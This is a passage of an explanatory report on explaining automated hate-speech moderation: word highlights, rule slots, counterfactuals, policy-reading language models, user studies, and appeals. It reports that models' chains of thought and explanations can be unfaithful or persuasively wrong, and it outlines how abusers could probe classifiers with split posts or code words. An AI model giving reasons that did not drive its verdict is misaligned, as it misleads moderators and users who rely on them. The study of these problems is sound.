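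They also report a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency and call it a trade-off. That seems to be a misreading, because high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good. A negative correlation therefore means that models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other.

One problem with measuring plausibility is that annotators mark different words. Muscato and colleagues divided the number of words that both annotators marked by the number that either marked, and got 0.35 for the English posts and 0.67 for a set of Portuguese comments marked by two experts. In one post attacking supporters of immigration, only the annotator who called it offensive marked the word "idiot", while the two who called it hate speech marked mostly words about immigration and Islam. A highlight can therefore match one person's reasons and still score badly against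 the majority's. The newer training methods can use the share of annotators who marked each word instead of a majority vote.

A highlight can also become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In *Rationale-Guided Few-Shot Classification to Detect Abusive Language* (2023), Saha, Sheth and colleagues trained a model on HateXplain to jointly predict the label, the target and the words people had marked. They then used its predictions to tell a second classifier which words in a new dataset to weight most. The predicted words matched people's marks about 30% better on token F1 than those from LIME or SHAP, but were only about as faithful.

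The biggest problem for the bus post is that HateXplain's annotators marked reasons only in hateful and offensive posts. Mathew and colleagues trained the model to spread its attention evenly over normal posts, so nothing in the data identifies "called me" as a reason to leave a post alone. Slurs are among the words that annotators marked most often, so a model trained this way would probably highlight only the slur in the bus post. Annotators could also mark the words that make a post harmless, which would be more useful for posts that report abuse.

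### Filling in the parts of a rule

Highlights don't show who said what about whom. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, come closer to showing this by building the explanation from the policy. They argue that examples alone can't teach a classifier the policy. "Immigrants are parasites" breaks a typical hate speech rule but "Artists are parasites" doesn't, because the rule protects immigration status but not profession. Human moderators can read this in their guidelines, but classifiers aren't given those guidelines.

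One system breaks each rule into slots. The rule against dehumanising people has slots for a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. A post breaks the rule only if its words fill all three. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison but no protected characteristic, so it stays up. Another slot records the author's rejection of a view, as in "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty", and a post that fills it is acceptable.

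Crowd workers marked the slots in 3,535 posts, most of them written to fool an earlier classifier. The model predicts which slots a post contains and then fills them with words. A fixed procedure turns the filled slots into a verdict. This last step is faithful by design because only the slots determine the verdict. The network's choice of words for each slot is still as hard to explain as any other classifier's output.

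Calabrese and colleagues also showed why such a check is needed. They trained the same ordinary classifier five times, changing only its random starting point. All five versions had an F1 of 79% to 81%, but their accuracy on harmless sentences that merely mention a group ranged from 21% to 61%. Developers could not have seen this difference from the usual test score.

The slot structure lowers accuracy somewhat. The slot system's F1 for detecting abuse was 75%, against about 80% for the ordinary classifier, and it reproduced the complete set of slots exactly for only 14% of posts. Crowd workers matched one another's slots exactly on just 22% of the harmless posts, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. In a post about keeping foxes away from pets, the system filled the target slot with "apes", a word that wasn't in the post. When a post mentioned several groups, it often attached the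 insult to the wrong one.

The system also performed poorly on posts that reject abuse. People usually reject a hateful view by attacking whoever holds it, and the system recorded the attack as a derogatory opinion. Only 40 of the harmless posts had the rejection slot filled, so there were few examples to learn from.

The bus post would fail here too. "Me" fills the target slot, and the slur supplies the protected characteristic and the derogatory opinion. The writer never says that the man was wrong, so the rejection slot is empty and the rule requires removing the post. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a slot for the person who holds the opinion, which here would contain "a man on the bus". Even without it, the writer could see the filled slots and object that the derogatory opinion belongs to someone else, which is much more specific than "this isn't hate speech".

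### Showing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes an edit to a post that would have changed the decision. To find one, a program scores edited versions of the post and keeps the smallest edit that brings the score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, replacing the slur in the bus post with the words "a slur" might lower the score to 0.22. The platform could then tell the writer that the post would have stayed up without that word.

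The message is true and easy to act on, but it doesn't explain why the word broke a rule. If the platform allows people to report slurs, following the message means working around the classifier's mistake. Mishra and colleagues note that good non-abusive rewrites are hard to generate, and that users may find them paternalistic because the platform appears to be telling them how to express their opinions.

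The same message would help an abuser find a spelling that gets through. Mishra and colleagues suggest that developers could use counterfactuals to find which disguised words a system misses. Developers can also choose edits that test a particular distinction. If they change the bus post to "I called a man on the bus a [slur] and nobody said a word" and the score is still 0.91, the classifier doesn't separate the two posts, even though the writer is now the attacker.

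A moderation decision can be explained by editing the text and checking whether the decision changes, but the edits have to be small. The gap-filling model used by Balkır and colleagues turned one template beginning "I hate" into "This is a subreddit I hate." That changes both the word order and the target, so nobody could tell which change affected the decision.

To explain decisions to users, Mishra and colleagues prefer a system that highlights the relevant words in a post and selects a reason from a prepared list, such as the platform's rules. If someone writes "You f\*\*\*, why do you have to support that team??", the platform would highlight the opening words and cite its rule against swearing at others. This requires a system that can match a post to the right rule, and it may or may not make users more likely to accept a decision.

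### Language models that read the policy

Large language models can compare a post with a written policy directly. In an approach often called policy-as-prompt, the developer gives the model both texts, and the model returns a verdict with reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models trained for this, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled posts and be retrained when the policy changes. With these models, the developer edits the policy text instead.

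OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and examples close to the boundary. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (pieces of words), or about a page. The model first works through the policy in a separate stretch of text, its chain of thought, and then answers in whatever format the developer has asked for. The answer may be just a 0 or a 1, or it may include the number of the rule, a level of confidence and a sentence or two of explanation.

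Suppose a platform's rule H1 bans slurs against a person, and rule H2 allows users to describe slurs that others have used. A good explanation for the bus post would be "Allowed under H2: the writer describes a slur that a man used against them." This covers the intent, the abusive word and the target, and the writer or a moderator can check it against the post.

These models are accurate for their size but still make many errors. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if it was right on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. On a set of moderation examples from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of about 83%. None of these figures is specific to abusive language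 or measures how often the models recognise a reported slur.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run. In some areas, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content needs a closer look, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. This arrangement would suit the bus post, because its score of 0.91 would trigger a check against the policy instead of immediate removal.

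The approach has since spread. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). *Iris Content Guard* (2026) introduces a new moderation model and compares it with three models built to apply a policy from the prompt: the two from OpenAI and Shieldstral, a much smaller one from the French company Mistral. The new model receives no policy when it runs, so developers are still making models with the rules built in.

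### Whether the stated reasons decided the verdict

A language model can give plausible reasons that are not faithful to how it reached its decision. OpenAI began training Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for judgements that matched those of human experts. This reward improves the verdicts, but a model can receive it for a correct verdict even when its reasons are wrong.

OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought of gpt-oss-safeguard so that developers can see how the model reasons about a policy. However, it warns that the chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A moderator could therefore read a chain of thought that relies on a rule the platform doesn't have.

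According to the model's page at Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, the raw chain of thought is for developers and safety staff, not general users. A platform could instead show the writer of the bus post the short reason in the final answer. OpenAI advises developers to have the model "decide, then justify briefly", so this reason comes after the verdict. It may be a fair summary of the chain of thought, but the format does not guarantee that.

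Some research deliberately generates explanations after the label has been chosen. *GSPR* (2025), which concerns models that reason about safety policies, includes a prompt that gives the model the correct label and asks it to explain why that label applies. These explanations may be sound, but they can't have affected the choice of label. A model trained on them could learn to argue well for any label it is given.

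The tests in OpenAI's report cover accuracy, bias, invented facts and resistance to manipulation, but not whether the stated reasons determine the verdict. A platform could test this by adapting the idea behind comprehensiveness. If the model says it allowed the bus post because the writer is reporting someone else's slur, the platform can change the post to "You're a [slur], and nobody on this bus will say a word." The writer is no longer reporting a slur, so the verdict should change. The platform can also delete rule H2 from the policy. If the model still allows the original post and still cites a right to report slurs, the written rule did not decide the case.

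A third check is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the writer's dialect. If the verdict changes and the reasons never mention dialect, they left out something that affected the decision. Failing any of the three checks shows that the reasons are unfaithful, but they could still be unfaithful after passing all three. Each check takes only a few extra runs of the model.

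How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the reader. A developer fixing the system needs faithful reasons, because unfaithful ones lead to the wrong repair. Faithfulness matters less to the writer of the bus post, because a moderator can check a stated reason against the post whether or not that reason produced the removal.

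## Whether explanations help moderators, posters and people who report abuse

Researchers have tested explanations on moderators, on users whose posts were removed and on users who report other people's posts. They measured four effects that are easily confused: how quickly people decide, how accurately they decide, whether posters think the decision was fair (perceived fairness) and whether posters break fewer rules afterwards (later compliance).

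An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another. If a highlighted slur leads a moderator to confirm the removal of the bus post in five seconds, the decision is fast but wrong. A well-written notice might persuade the writer that the removal was fair, and so prevent an appeal that should succeed.

### Highlighted words and moderators' errors

Highlights would be most valuable if they helped moderators notice a classifier's mistakes. Carton, Mei and Resnick tested this on 480 crowd workers in the United States in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020). Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussions and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic, choosing among four ranges from 0–25% to 75–100%. The correct answers came from 54 other people who had rated the same comments. Workers earned a small bonus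 for each correct guess.

The team chose many comments that the classifier had got wrong, so that there would be errors for the highlights to help workers correct. Some workers saw only the classifier's prediction, some saw only its highlights, and others saw both or neither.

| What workers saw | Accuracy | Misses | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
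| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

Neither showing workers the classifier's prediction nor adding highlights improved their accuracy. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the classifier from 43.2% to 53.5%, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Adding highlights did not significantly change this effect.

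Highlights did change which mistakes people made. On their own, they raised the miss rate by almost eight percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by almost five. Carton and colleagues suggest that workers focused on the highlighted words and overlooked abuse elsewhere in the comment. Comments that the classifier rated harmless had few or no highlights, and workers were less likely to question a comment without highlights than one with them.

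The clear benefit of highlights was that they offset the roughly 1.7 seconds per comment that workers spent reading the prediction. Highlights from a plain list of toxic words worked about as well as those from a neural network.

These workers were guessing other people's opinions rather than applying a rule, and the classifier was right on only 37.5% of the comments, compared with 86% on an ordinary sample. Trained moderators with a better classifier might behave differently. Still, a highlight shows which words raised the score, but a moderator needs to know whether those words are abusive in this post. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a toxicity classifier's mistakes. On harmless comments that the classifier had flagged, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was innocent in context. One of these comments was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton.

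### Generic and structured explanations

Professional moderators benefited from explanations that linked a post's words to the rule. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, a generic explanation that would be the same for any post breaking that rule. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, with tags on the post marking the slots from Calabrese's earlier system, such as the target and the dehumanising comparison.

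Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Generic explanations changed that by only 0.02 seconds, while structured ones saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. For the 18,900 flagged posts in the hypothetical million posts, structured explanations would save about seven of 95 hours.

Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the tags, 13 didn't change and three became slower. The three slower moderators had all worked with the tagged posts first. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, so the slower ones may have needed time to adjust.

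Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. To imitate a fallible system, the team included 10% of posts that broke no rule and another 10% that broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Moderators didn't do measurably worse on these posts, probably because they knew the policy well enough to ignore a bad tag.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations, and 60% said they had used them consistently. For the generic explanations, 80% said they had looked at them only when in doubt and 12% said they had ignored them. A platform that shows moderators the text of the rule beside each post may therefore be showing them something few routinely read.

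Calabrese and colleagues used corrected human annotations as the tags because the best available system scored an F1 of only 53% at producing them. They simulated a system that was right 80% of the time. The 7.4% is what good tags could save, and today's models may not produce tags that good.

### Reasons that persuade people of the wrong answer

Written explanations can help people moderate posts whose abuse is only implied. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers also saw a short explanation of which group a post targeted and what stereotype it implied, or of why a harmless post was harmless.

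Explanations written by experts raised workers' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic. Explanations from the language model GPT-3.5 raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, largely because only 60% of its explanations for those posts were correct. GPT-3.5 explained one toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of the workers who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

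Both kinds of explanation raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Even an explanation that named only the targeted group, in a word or two, added about four seconds, so the extra time went more on thinking than on reading. Zhang and colleagues consider the delay justifiable because the decisions matter. Their workers were new to the rules and became slower but more accurate, while Snapchat's moderators became faster but no more accurate. A platform therefore can't assume that the same explanation will improve both speed and accuracy.

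Explanations that argue for a given verdict produced a more worrying result. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) took 100 tweets from HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues' collection, and had GPT-3 explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it wasn't. Then 2,400 people rated the tweets for hatefulness from 1 to 5, some without any explanation and others after reading one or both.

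| Explanation shown | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One-sided explanations moved readers towards their conclusions, except that arguing a tweet was hateful had no effect when readers already considered it hateful. In one tweet, the writer told critics to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 generated an explanation that this was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. Two of three raters called the tweet non-hateful when they saw no explanation, and two of three called it hateful when they saw GPT-3's.

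Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation differed from the majority of three other raters who saw none. Two groups of three will sometimes disagree by chance, and the team didn't measure how often, so the shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that one-sided reasons sway people.

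Showing both arguments barely changed the averages. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step for both sides, misclassifications also fell, but the two arguments together averaged 173 words. 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with these texts never scrolled to the end.

Current models make fewer outright mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write better, and GPT-3's fluent explanations were already persuasive when they were wrong. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had 18 annotators rate explanations of hate speech by systems built on newer models, Claude and Llama. The English and French explanations scored around 4 out of 5 or higher for content and fluency, and the Greek ones scored lower. Annotators also noted that the explanations occasionally exaggerated how toxic a text was. High ratings show that people like an explanation, but Wang and colleagues' readers also gave fairly good marks to explanations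 that misled them. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to include wrong ones and count how many people notice.

### Posters: fairness and later behaviour

The most direct evidence on how fair posters find removals comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators decide whether to explain a removal. At the time of the study, the site itself didn't notify posters. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that sampled recent posts from random subreddits, checked three hours later which ones moderators had removed, and invited the people who had posted them to take a survey. About 8% of those invited responded, which left 907 usable answers.

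Few respondents were happy about the removal. About 60% disagreed that it was fair, and in the free-text answers 37% said they didn't understand why it had happened. About 42% hadn't noticed it until they received the survey invitation.

Only 360 of the 907 respondents had received an explanation. Those who had were more likely to consider the removal fair, after the team controlled for age, education, gender and experience on Reddit. The standardised coefficient was 0.384, or about one point on the five-point scale given the spread of the answers. The link with the stated likelihood of posting again was much weaker, with a coefficient of 0.088, or about a quarter of a point.

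Among people who received an explanation, those who learned something new from it considered the removal of their post fairer. It made no significant difference whether the explanation came from a person or a bot, or whether it arrived as a comment, a private message or a short label on the post.

Users who said they had read the rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair. Jhaver and colleagues point out that some rules were vague or hard to follow, and that some users had posts removed despite trying to comply. Users who have read the rules can better recognise a wrongful removal, so their dissatisfaction may be a useful sign of error.

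The survey can't show that explanations caused the better attitudes. Subreddits that explain removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators. The researchers also didn't judge whether each removal was correct. Perceived fairness is a risky target for a platform, since a convincing notice could improve it by making wrongful removals easier to accept.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which can explain every removal with less work for moderators.

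Removal may teach people something even without an explanation. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes University of Florida research that linked removal to fewer rule violations and better posts afterwards. To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare explained removals with unexplained ones, not with posts that stayed up.

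Explanations can also affect people other than the sanctioned poster. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) followed 5.9 million users of two large subreddits over 13 months and found that seeing why moderators had sanctioned someone else significantly changed how bystanders behaved. A public explanation may therefore do more good than a private one, though it also exposes the poster.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied a far larger set of explanations, 11.8 million moderation messages to 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. They measured three outcomes in users' later behaviour. Self-censorship was an unusually large drop in posting, resistance was an unusually high rate of further removals, and compliance was the probability that a user showed neither.

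Messages from bots were associated with the most compliance and the least self-censorship, while messages from a subreddit's shared "modteam" account were associated with the most self-censorship, which the researchers attribute partly to the account being impersonal. But moderators didn't assign cases to bots at random. If bots mostly handle simple slips such as a missing tag, the users they message would be easier to correct no matter who wrote to them. The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in usernames, which will misclassify some accounts.

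Advice from routine cases may not carry over to abusive language. Detailed explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire for serious violations. Messages that appealed to consideration for others or were emotionally emphatic worked better in serious cases than in routine ones. Most of the Reddit evidence covers every kind of removal, including those for wrong formats and off-topic posts. People who forget a tag usually want to get it right next time, which may not be true of people who post slurs to hurt strangers.

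A platform can also let users respond to the system. Molina and Sundar (2022), whose experiment Zhou and colleagues summarise, found that people's trust in moderation depends on what they associate with its apparent source, such as a human or a machine. Letting users give feedback increased their sense of agency, but a feedback box that nobody reads could do the same, at least until users notice that nothing changes.

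### Helping people report abuse

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU law governing how platforms moderate content, users who report illegal content must explain why it is illegal. Most people don't know which law a post might break. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help, using German criminal law and a copy of Facebook's reporting process.

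The analysis covered 450 people living in Germany, after 39 of the 489 recruited were excluded for having technical problems or reporting harmless posts. Everyone saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the legal provision that each illegal post broke. One group of 150 had no assistance. A second group of 150 had an assistant that suggested one provision and justified it briefly. For the third group of 150, the assistant gave arguments for and against several provisions without choosing one. The assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The version that did not choose a provision erred by giving the wrong one stronger supporting arguments.

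| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides were correct 28 percentage points more often than people who saw a single suggestion. The gain was largest when the wrong provision was close to the right one, and smaller when it was irrelevant, because many people spotted that error anyway. When the AI was right, people who saw the single suggestion were faster and slightly more accurate, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

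Which design is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in a share *w* of cases, people shown a single suggestion are correct in 0.867(1 − *w*) + 0.46*w* of cases, and people shown arguments for and against are correct in 0.82(1 − *w*) + 0.74*w*. These rates are equal at *w* ≈ 0.14. Showing both sides gives more correct reports above that point, while the single suggestion does slightly better below it, if the small gap is real. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing both sides selectively, for example when the model's confidence is low.

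Although participants made better choices, they didn't give better reasons for them. Two trained coders rated their written explanations and found no reliable difference between the three groups in how fully or how well they argued. The law asks for a substantiated explanation, so someone could name the right provision in a report and still argue for it badly. Seeing both sides didn't make people more moderate either. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of the people who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could also be due to chance.

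The main accuracy tests compared the two assistants with each other, so they don't show how much either improves on reporting without help. The study also looked at people filing a report and didn't cover those whose reports a platform has rejected, who need to know why the post stayed up.

### Whether detailed reasons teach evasion

Platforms have a reason to keep explanations vague. If a notice says that a post would have stayed up without one particular word, an abuser can misspell the word and post again. The research on posters can't rule this out, because users who learn the rule and users who learn to evade the classifier both have fewer posts removed. Zhou and colleagues would count both groups as compliant under their measure, and they note that it remains unclear whether continued posting after an explanation reflects real compliance or evasion of the rules.

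Researchers could distinguish a real drop in abuse from evasion by having people label a random sample of each user's later posts, including those the platform left up. If removals fall after an explanation but the share of abusive posts doesn't, users have learned from the explanation how to evade moderation. A platform could run this test itself by randomly varying how much detail its notices give.

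Existing research does measure a harm of vague reasons. More than a third of the Reddit respondents didn't know what they had done wrong, and someone who doesn't know that can't explain why the decision was mistaken. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) drew on 380 responses from people who had lost posts or accounts, and called for specific information in place of general transparency. The writer of the bus post could answer a notice that named the slur, but not one that only cited the rule on hate speech.

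A vague notice also gives less protection against evasion than it seems to. Suppose one word in the 14-word bus post triggers the removal. An abuser can find it by posting half of the words, seeing whether they stay up, and continuing to halve the part that contains the trigger. Four trial posts are enough. A notice that names the word saves an abuser those four posts, which are easy to make with spare accounts. A user who posts in good faith is unlikely to run such a search, and could be penalized for trying.

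The objection is much stronger for disguised abuse. Naming a slur typed in full reveals almost nothing, because everyone knows it is likely to break the rules. But on some forums "Skypes" worked as a code word for Jews only while moderators didn't recognise it, and if a notice singles it out, the people using it that way learn to choose another. Someone who was writing about the video-calling program, though, needs that detail to clear up the mistake.

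To appeal a removal, a poster needs to know the rule, the words at issue and how the platform interpreted them. The poster doesn't need the classifier's score, the threshold or the other terms on a list, which are more useful to an abuser than to an honest poster. A platform can therefore explain why it removed a specific post without revealing how its filter works. If it withholds a word because it is a code, a person should check the removal first, since the poster won't be able to.

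## How appeals inside a platform work

Something very similar to the invented bus post happened to Francie Latour, who was shopping for groceries when a man shouted a racist insult at her two young sons. She described the incident on Facebook, repeating the man's words. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, after only two friends had replied, and told her briefly that it violated the site's standards. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, used her experience as a case study in workshops on how users could challenge such decisions.

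### From the notice to the second decision

Suppose the platform tells the writer of the bus post that it removed the post for hate speech because the slur seemed to insult another user. The writer immediately sees the mistake and opens an appeal, which is a request that the platform review the decision. The writer could give several grounds, and each requires the reviewer to check something different.

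| Ground | What the writer might say | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The post doesn't break the rule | "I didn't insult anyone" | The post and the full rule |
| An exception covers it | "I was reporting what a man called me" | The rule's exceptions |
| Context is missing | "I had been posting about that journey all day" | The writer's other posts |
| Someone else posted it | "A hacker was using my account" | Login records |
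| The rule is wrong | "You shouldn't ban this word at all" | The power to change the rule |

According to *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), most appeal systems gave users no space to explain themselves. A reviewer in such a system sees only the classifier's input. That might be enough for the bus post, because its text includes the words "called me", but it would never be enough to show that an account had been hacked.

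The platform then has to route the appeal to a person or an automated system. Routing by the stated ground works better than reusing the classifier's score. An appeal that claims a quotation can go to a reviewer who checks who used the slur against whom, and an appeal about a hacked account can go to a security team. If the platform instead automatically rejected any appeal about a post that scored above 0.90, the bus post's score of 0.91 would decide both the original case and the appeal.

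The reviewer can restore the post, uphold the removal or choose something milder, such as a warning screen. Sometimes the reviewer concludes that the post broke a different rule from the one in the notice. The platform should then issue a new notice and allow a new appeal, since the writer has only argued about the first rule.

### Undoing the side effects

Restoring the post doesn't undo every effect of its removal, which can also add a strike, a mark on the account's record that counts towards later penalties. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes the strike system at Meta, which set up the Board to review its moderation decisions. A first strike usually brings only a warning. With more strikes, users can lose features such as live video, or Meta can stop recommending their accounts. Facebook, but not Instagram, also suspends accounts for increasing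 periods. Meta disables accounts that reach a threshold, with a separate threshold for severe strikes. Strikes expire after a year.

Wrongful strikes matter more as they accumulate. If a platform disabled accounts at five strikes, was right about nine removals in ten, and made its mistakes independently, the chance that all five strikes against an account were correct would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The other 41% of disabled accounts would have at least one wrongful strike and would be below the threshold without it. The figure would be higher for people who often write about racism, because the platform would repeat the same mistake on their posts.

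When a writer wins an appeal, the platform has to delete the strike, recalculate every penalty that depended on it and lift any that no longer apply. If the strike led the platform to disable the account, it has to restore it. Some losses can't be undone, since a user who wins on day ten of a 30-day ban on live video has already lost ten days. Platforms could delay minor penalties until they have decided the appeal, but abusers would then appeal everything to gain time, so this would suit mild violations better than threats.

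Lost reach is the hardest harm to repair. Friends mostly see a post in the hours after it goes up, and hardly anyone reads a post that returns a week later in its old place in the feed. The platform could give a restored post a new date and show it again. For someone like Latour, who wanted support from friends that day, a fast review would help much more than a correct one next week.

### When the person appealing is the one who reported

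If the recipient of "Nobody wants you on our bus, [slur]" reports it and the platform leaves it up, the recipient can appeal too, but is in a weaker position than the poster because the evidence often lies outside the post, rather than in words the platform misread. For example, the recipient may need to show that the post replies to something they wrote, that the slur applies to them, or that the same account has sent four such messages this month. A reviewer who opens only that post won't see these facts.

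The Oversight Board's case shows how badly this can go. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face and called her a "whore" in a third post. Meta reviewed the three posts together only after she complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaint twice. The first time, Meta removed only the sexual insult. The second time, it found the two threats and permanently disabled the account.

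Even a special review requested by Meta's own staff initially missed the worst posts and acted on the one with an obvious abusive word. Most people who report abuse don't know anyone at Meta. The Oversight Board agreed with the ban but criticized the delay, which left the journalist at risk and gave the account holder fewer chances to correct his behaviour.

Unlike a poster's appeal, a reporter's appeal can lead to a second appeal. If the reporter wins and the platform removes the post, its author can then appeal the removal. The platform needs a way to end the exchange, such as sending the author's appeal to a senior reviewer whose decision is final within the company. It also has to tell both people about each change without revealing to the author who made the report.

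### What makes a decision contestable

Even if a platform has an appeal button, its decisions can be almost impossible to challenge. Researchers call the ability to challenge such decisions contestability, but they disagree about what it includes.

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues adopt a broad definition of contestability from earlier work, as "mechanisms for users to understand, construct, shape and challenge model predictions". They contrast this with appeals, which may take place outside the system that made the decision and leave that system unchanged. Their example is Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its "real name" policy. He won his appeal and got his name back, but the same system went on suspending other Native American users with names like Lone Hill until the community turned to the press.

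In nine workshops in June 2020, 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed (people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists) proposed better representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion in the design. These ideas came from small groups and nobody built or tested them, but they go well beyond speeding up appeals. Representation, for example, affects who writes the rule about slurs.

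*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) quotes a definition by Alfrink and colleagues (2023) in which contestability protects people from faulty or unjust automated decisions by "ensuring the possibility of human intervention". Huang and Grote prefer a much narrower definition, in which a decision is contestable if the person affected gets information that can serve as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They also count milder remedies, such as a review, a correction or a rerun, as revoking it.

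One proposal is to keep complaints about a single decision separate from the question of whether anyone should use the system at all. Developers have to show that the system is reliable overall, which takes statistical expertise, while a layperson challenging one decision has to find the error in it.

A useful appeal needs both a reason for the removal and someone to read the reply, but each definition can be met without one of them. A platform could meet the narrow definition by sending the writer of the bus post a perfect explanation and then letting nobody read the reply, although Huang and Grote do say that a real challenge also depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards. Another platform could promise a human reviewer but give no reason for the removal, so the writer would not know what to argue.

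### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Huang and Grote then ask whether counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision, give people enough to challenge it. They distinguish challenging a decision from recourse, which means learning what to do differently next time. "Your post would have stayed up without that word" offers recourse. It helps the writer of the bus post get the next post through, but it assumes that the removal was correct.

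They also separate two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that the platform should review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires only the triggering standard. For the bus post, the words "called me" and the exception for reporting slurs would easily meet the triggering standard, and probably the overturn standard too.

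A counterfactual supports a challenge when it shows that the decision depended on something the rules don't allow it to depend on. Huang and Grote's clearest example is a rejected job applicant who learns that a white applicant with the same record would have got an interview. The equivalent in moderation might be a post in African American English that scored 0.85 but would have scored 0.60 in another dialect. The platform's rule covers slurs and insults, not dialect, so the writer has good grounds to demand a review.

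Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and a platform will usually report the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For the post in dialect, that might be deleting one swear word, and the writer would never learn that the dialect mattered. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals a forbidden reason, even if it isn't the smallest change. They also warn that decision-makers who choose which counterfactual to disclose can pick the least embarrassing one.

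Disclosing all of them soon becomes impractical. A hiring system might accept a white man but reject both a white woman and a Black man, so someone has to test race and sex separately and together. With *k* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to test, which is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Counterfactuals are much less useful for other kinds of error, such as bad input. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its file has the wrong debt figure. A counterfactual might reveal this, but it would be simpler to show her the file and ask whether it is correct. Similarly, no edit to the text of a post will show that a hacker wrote it.

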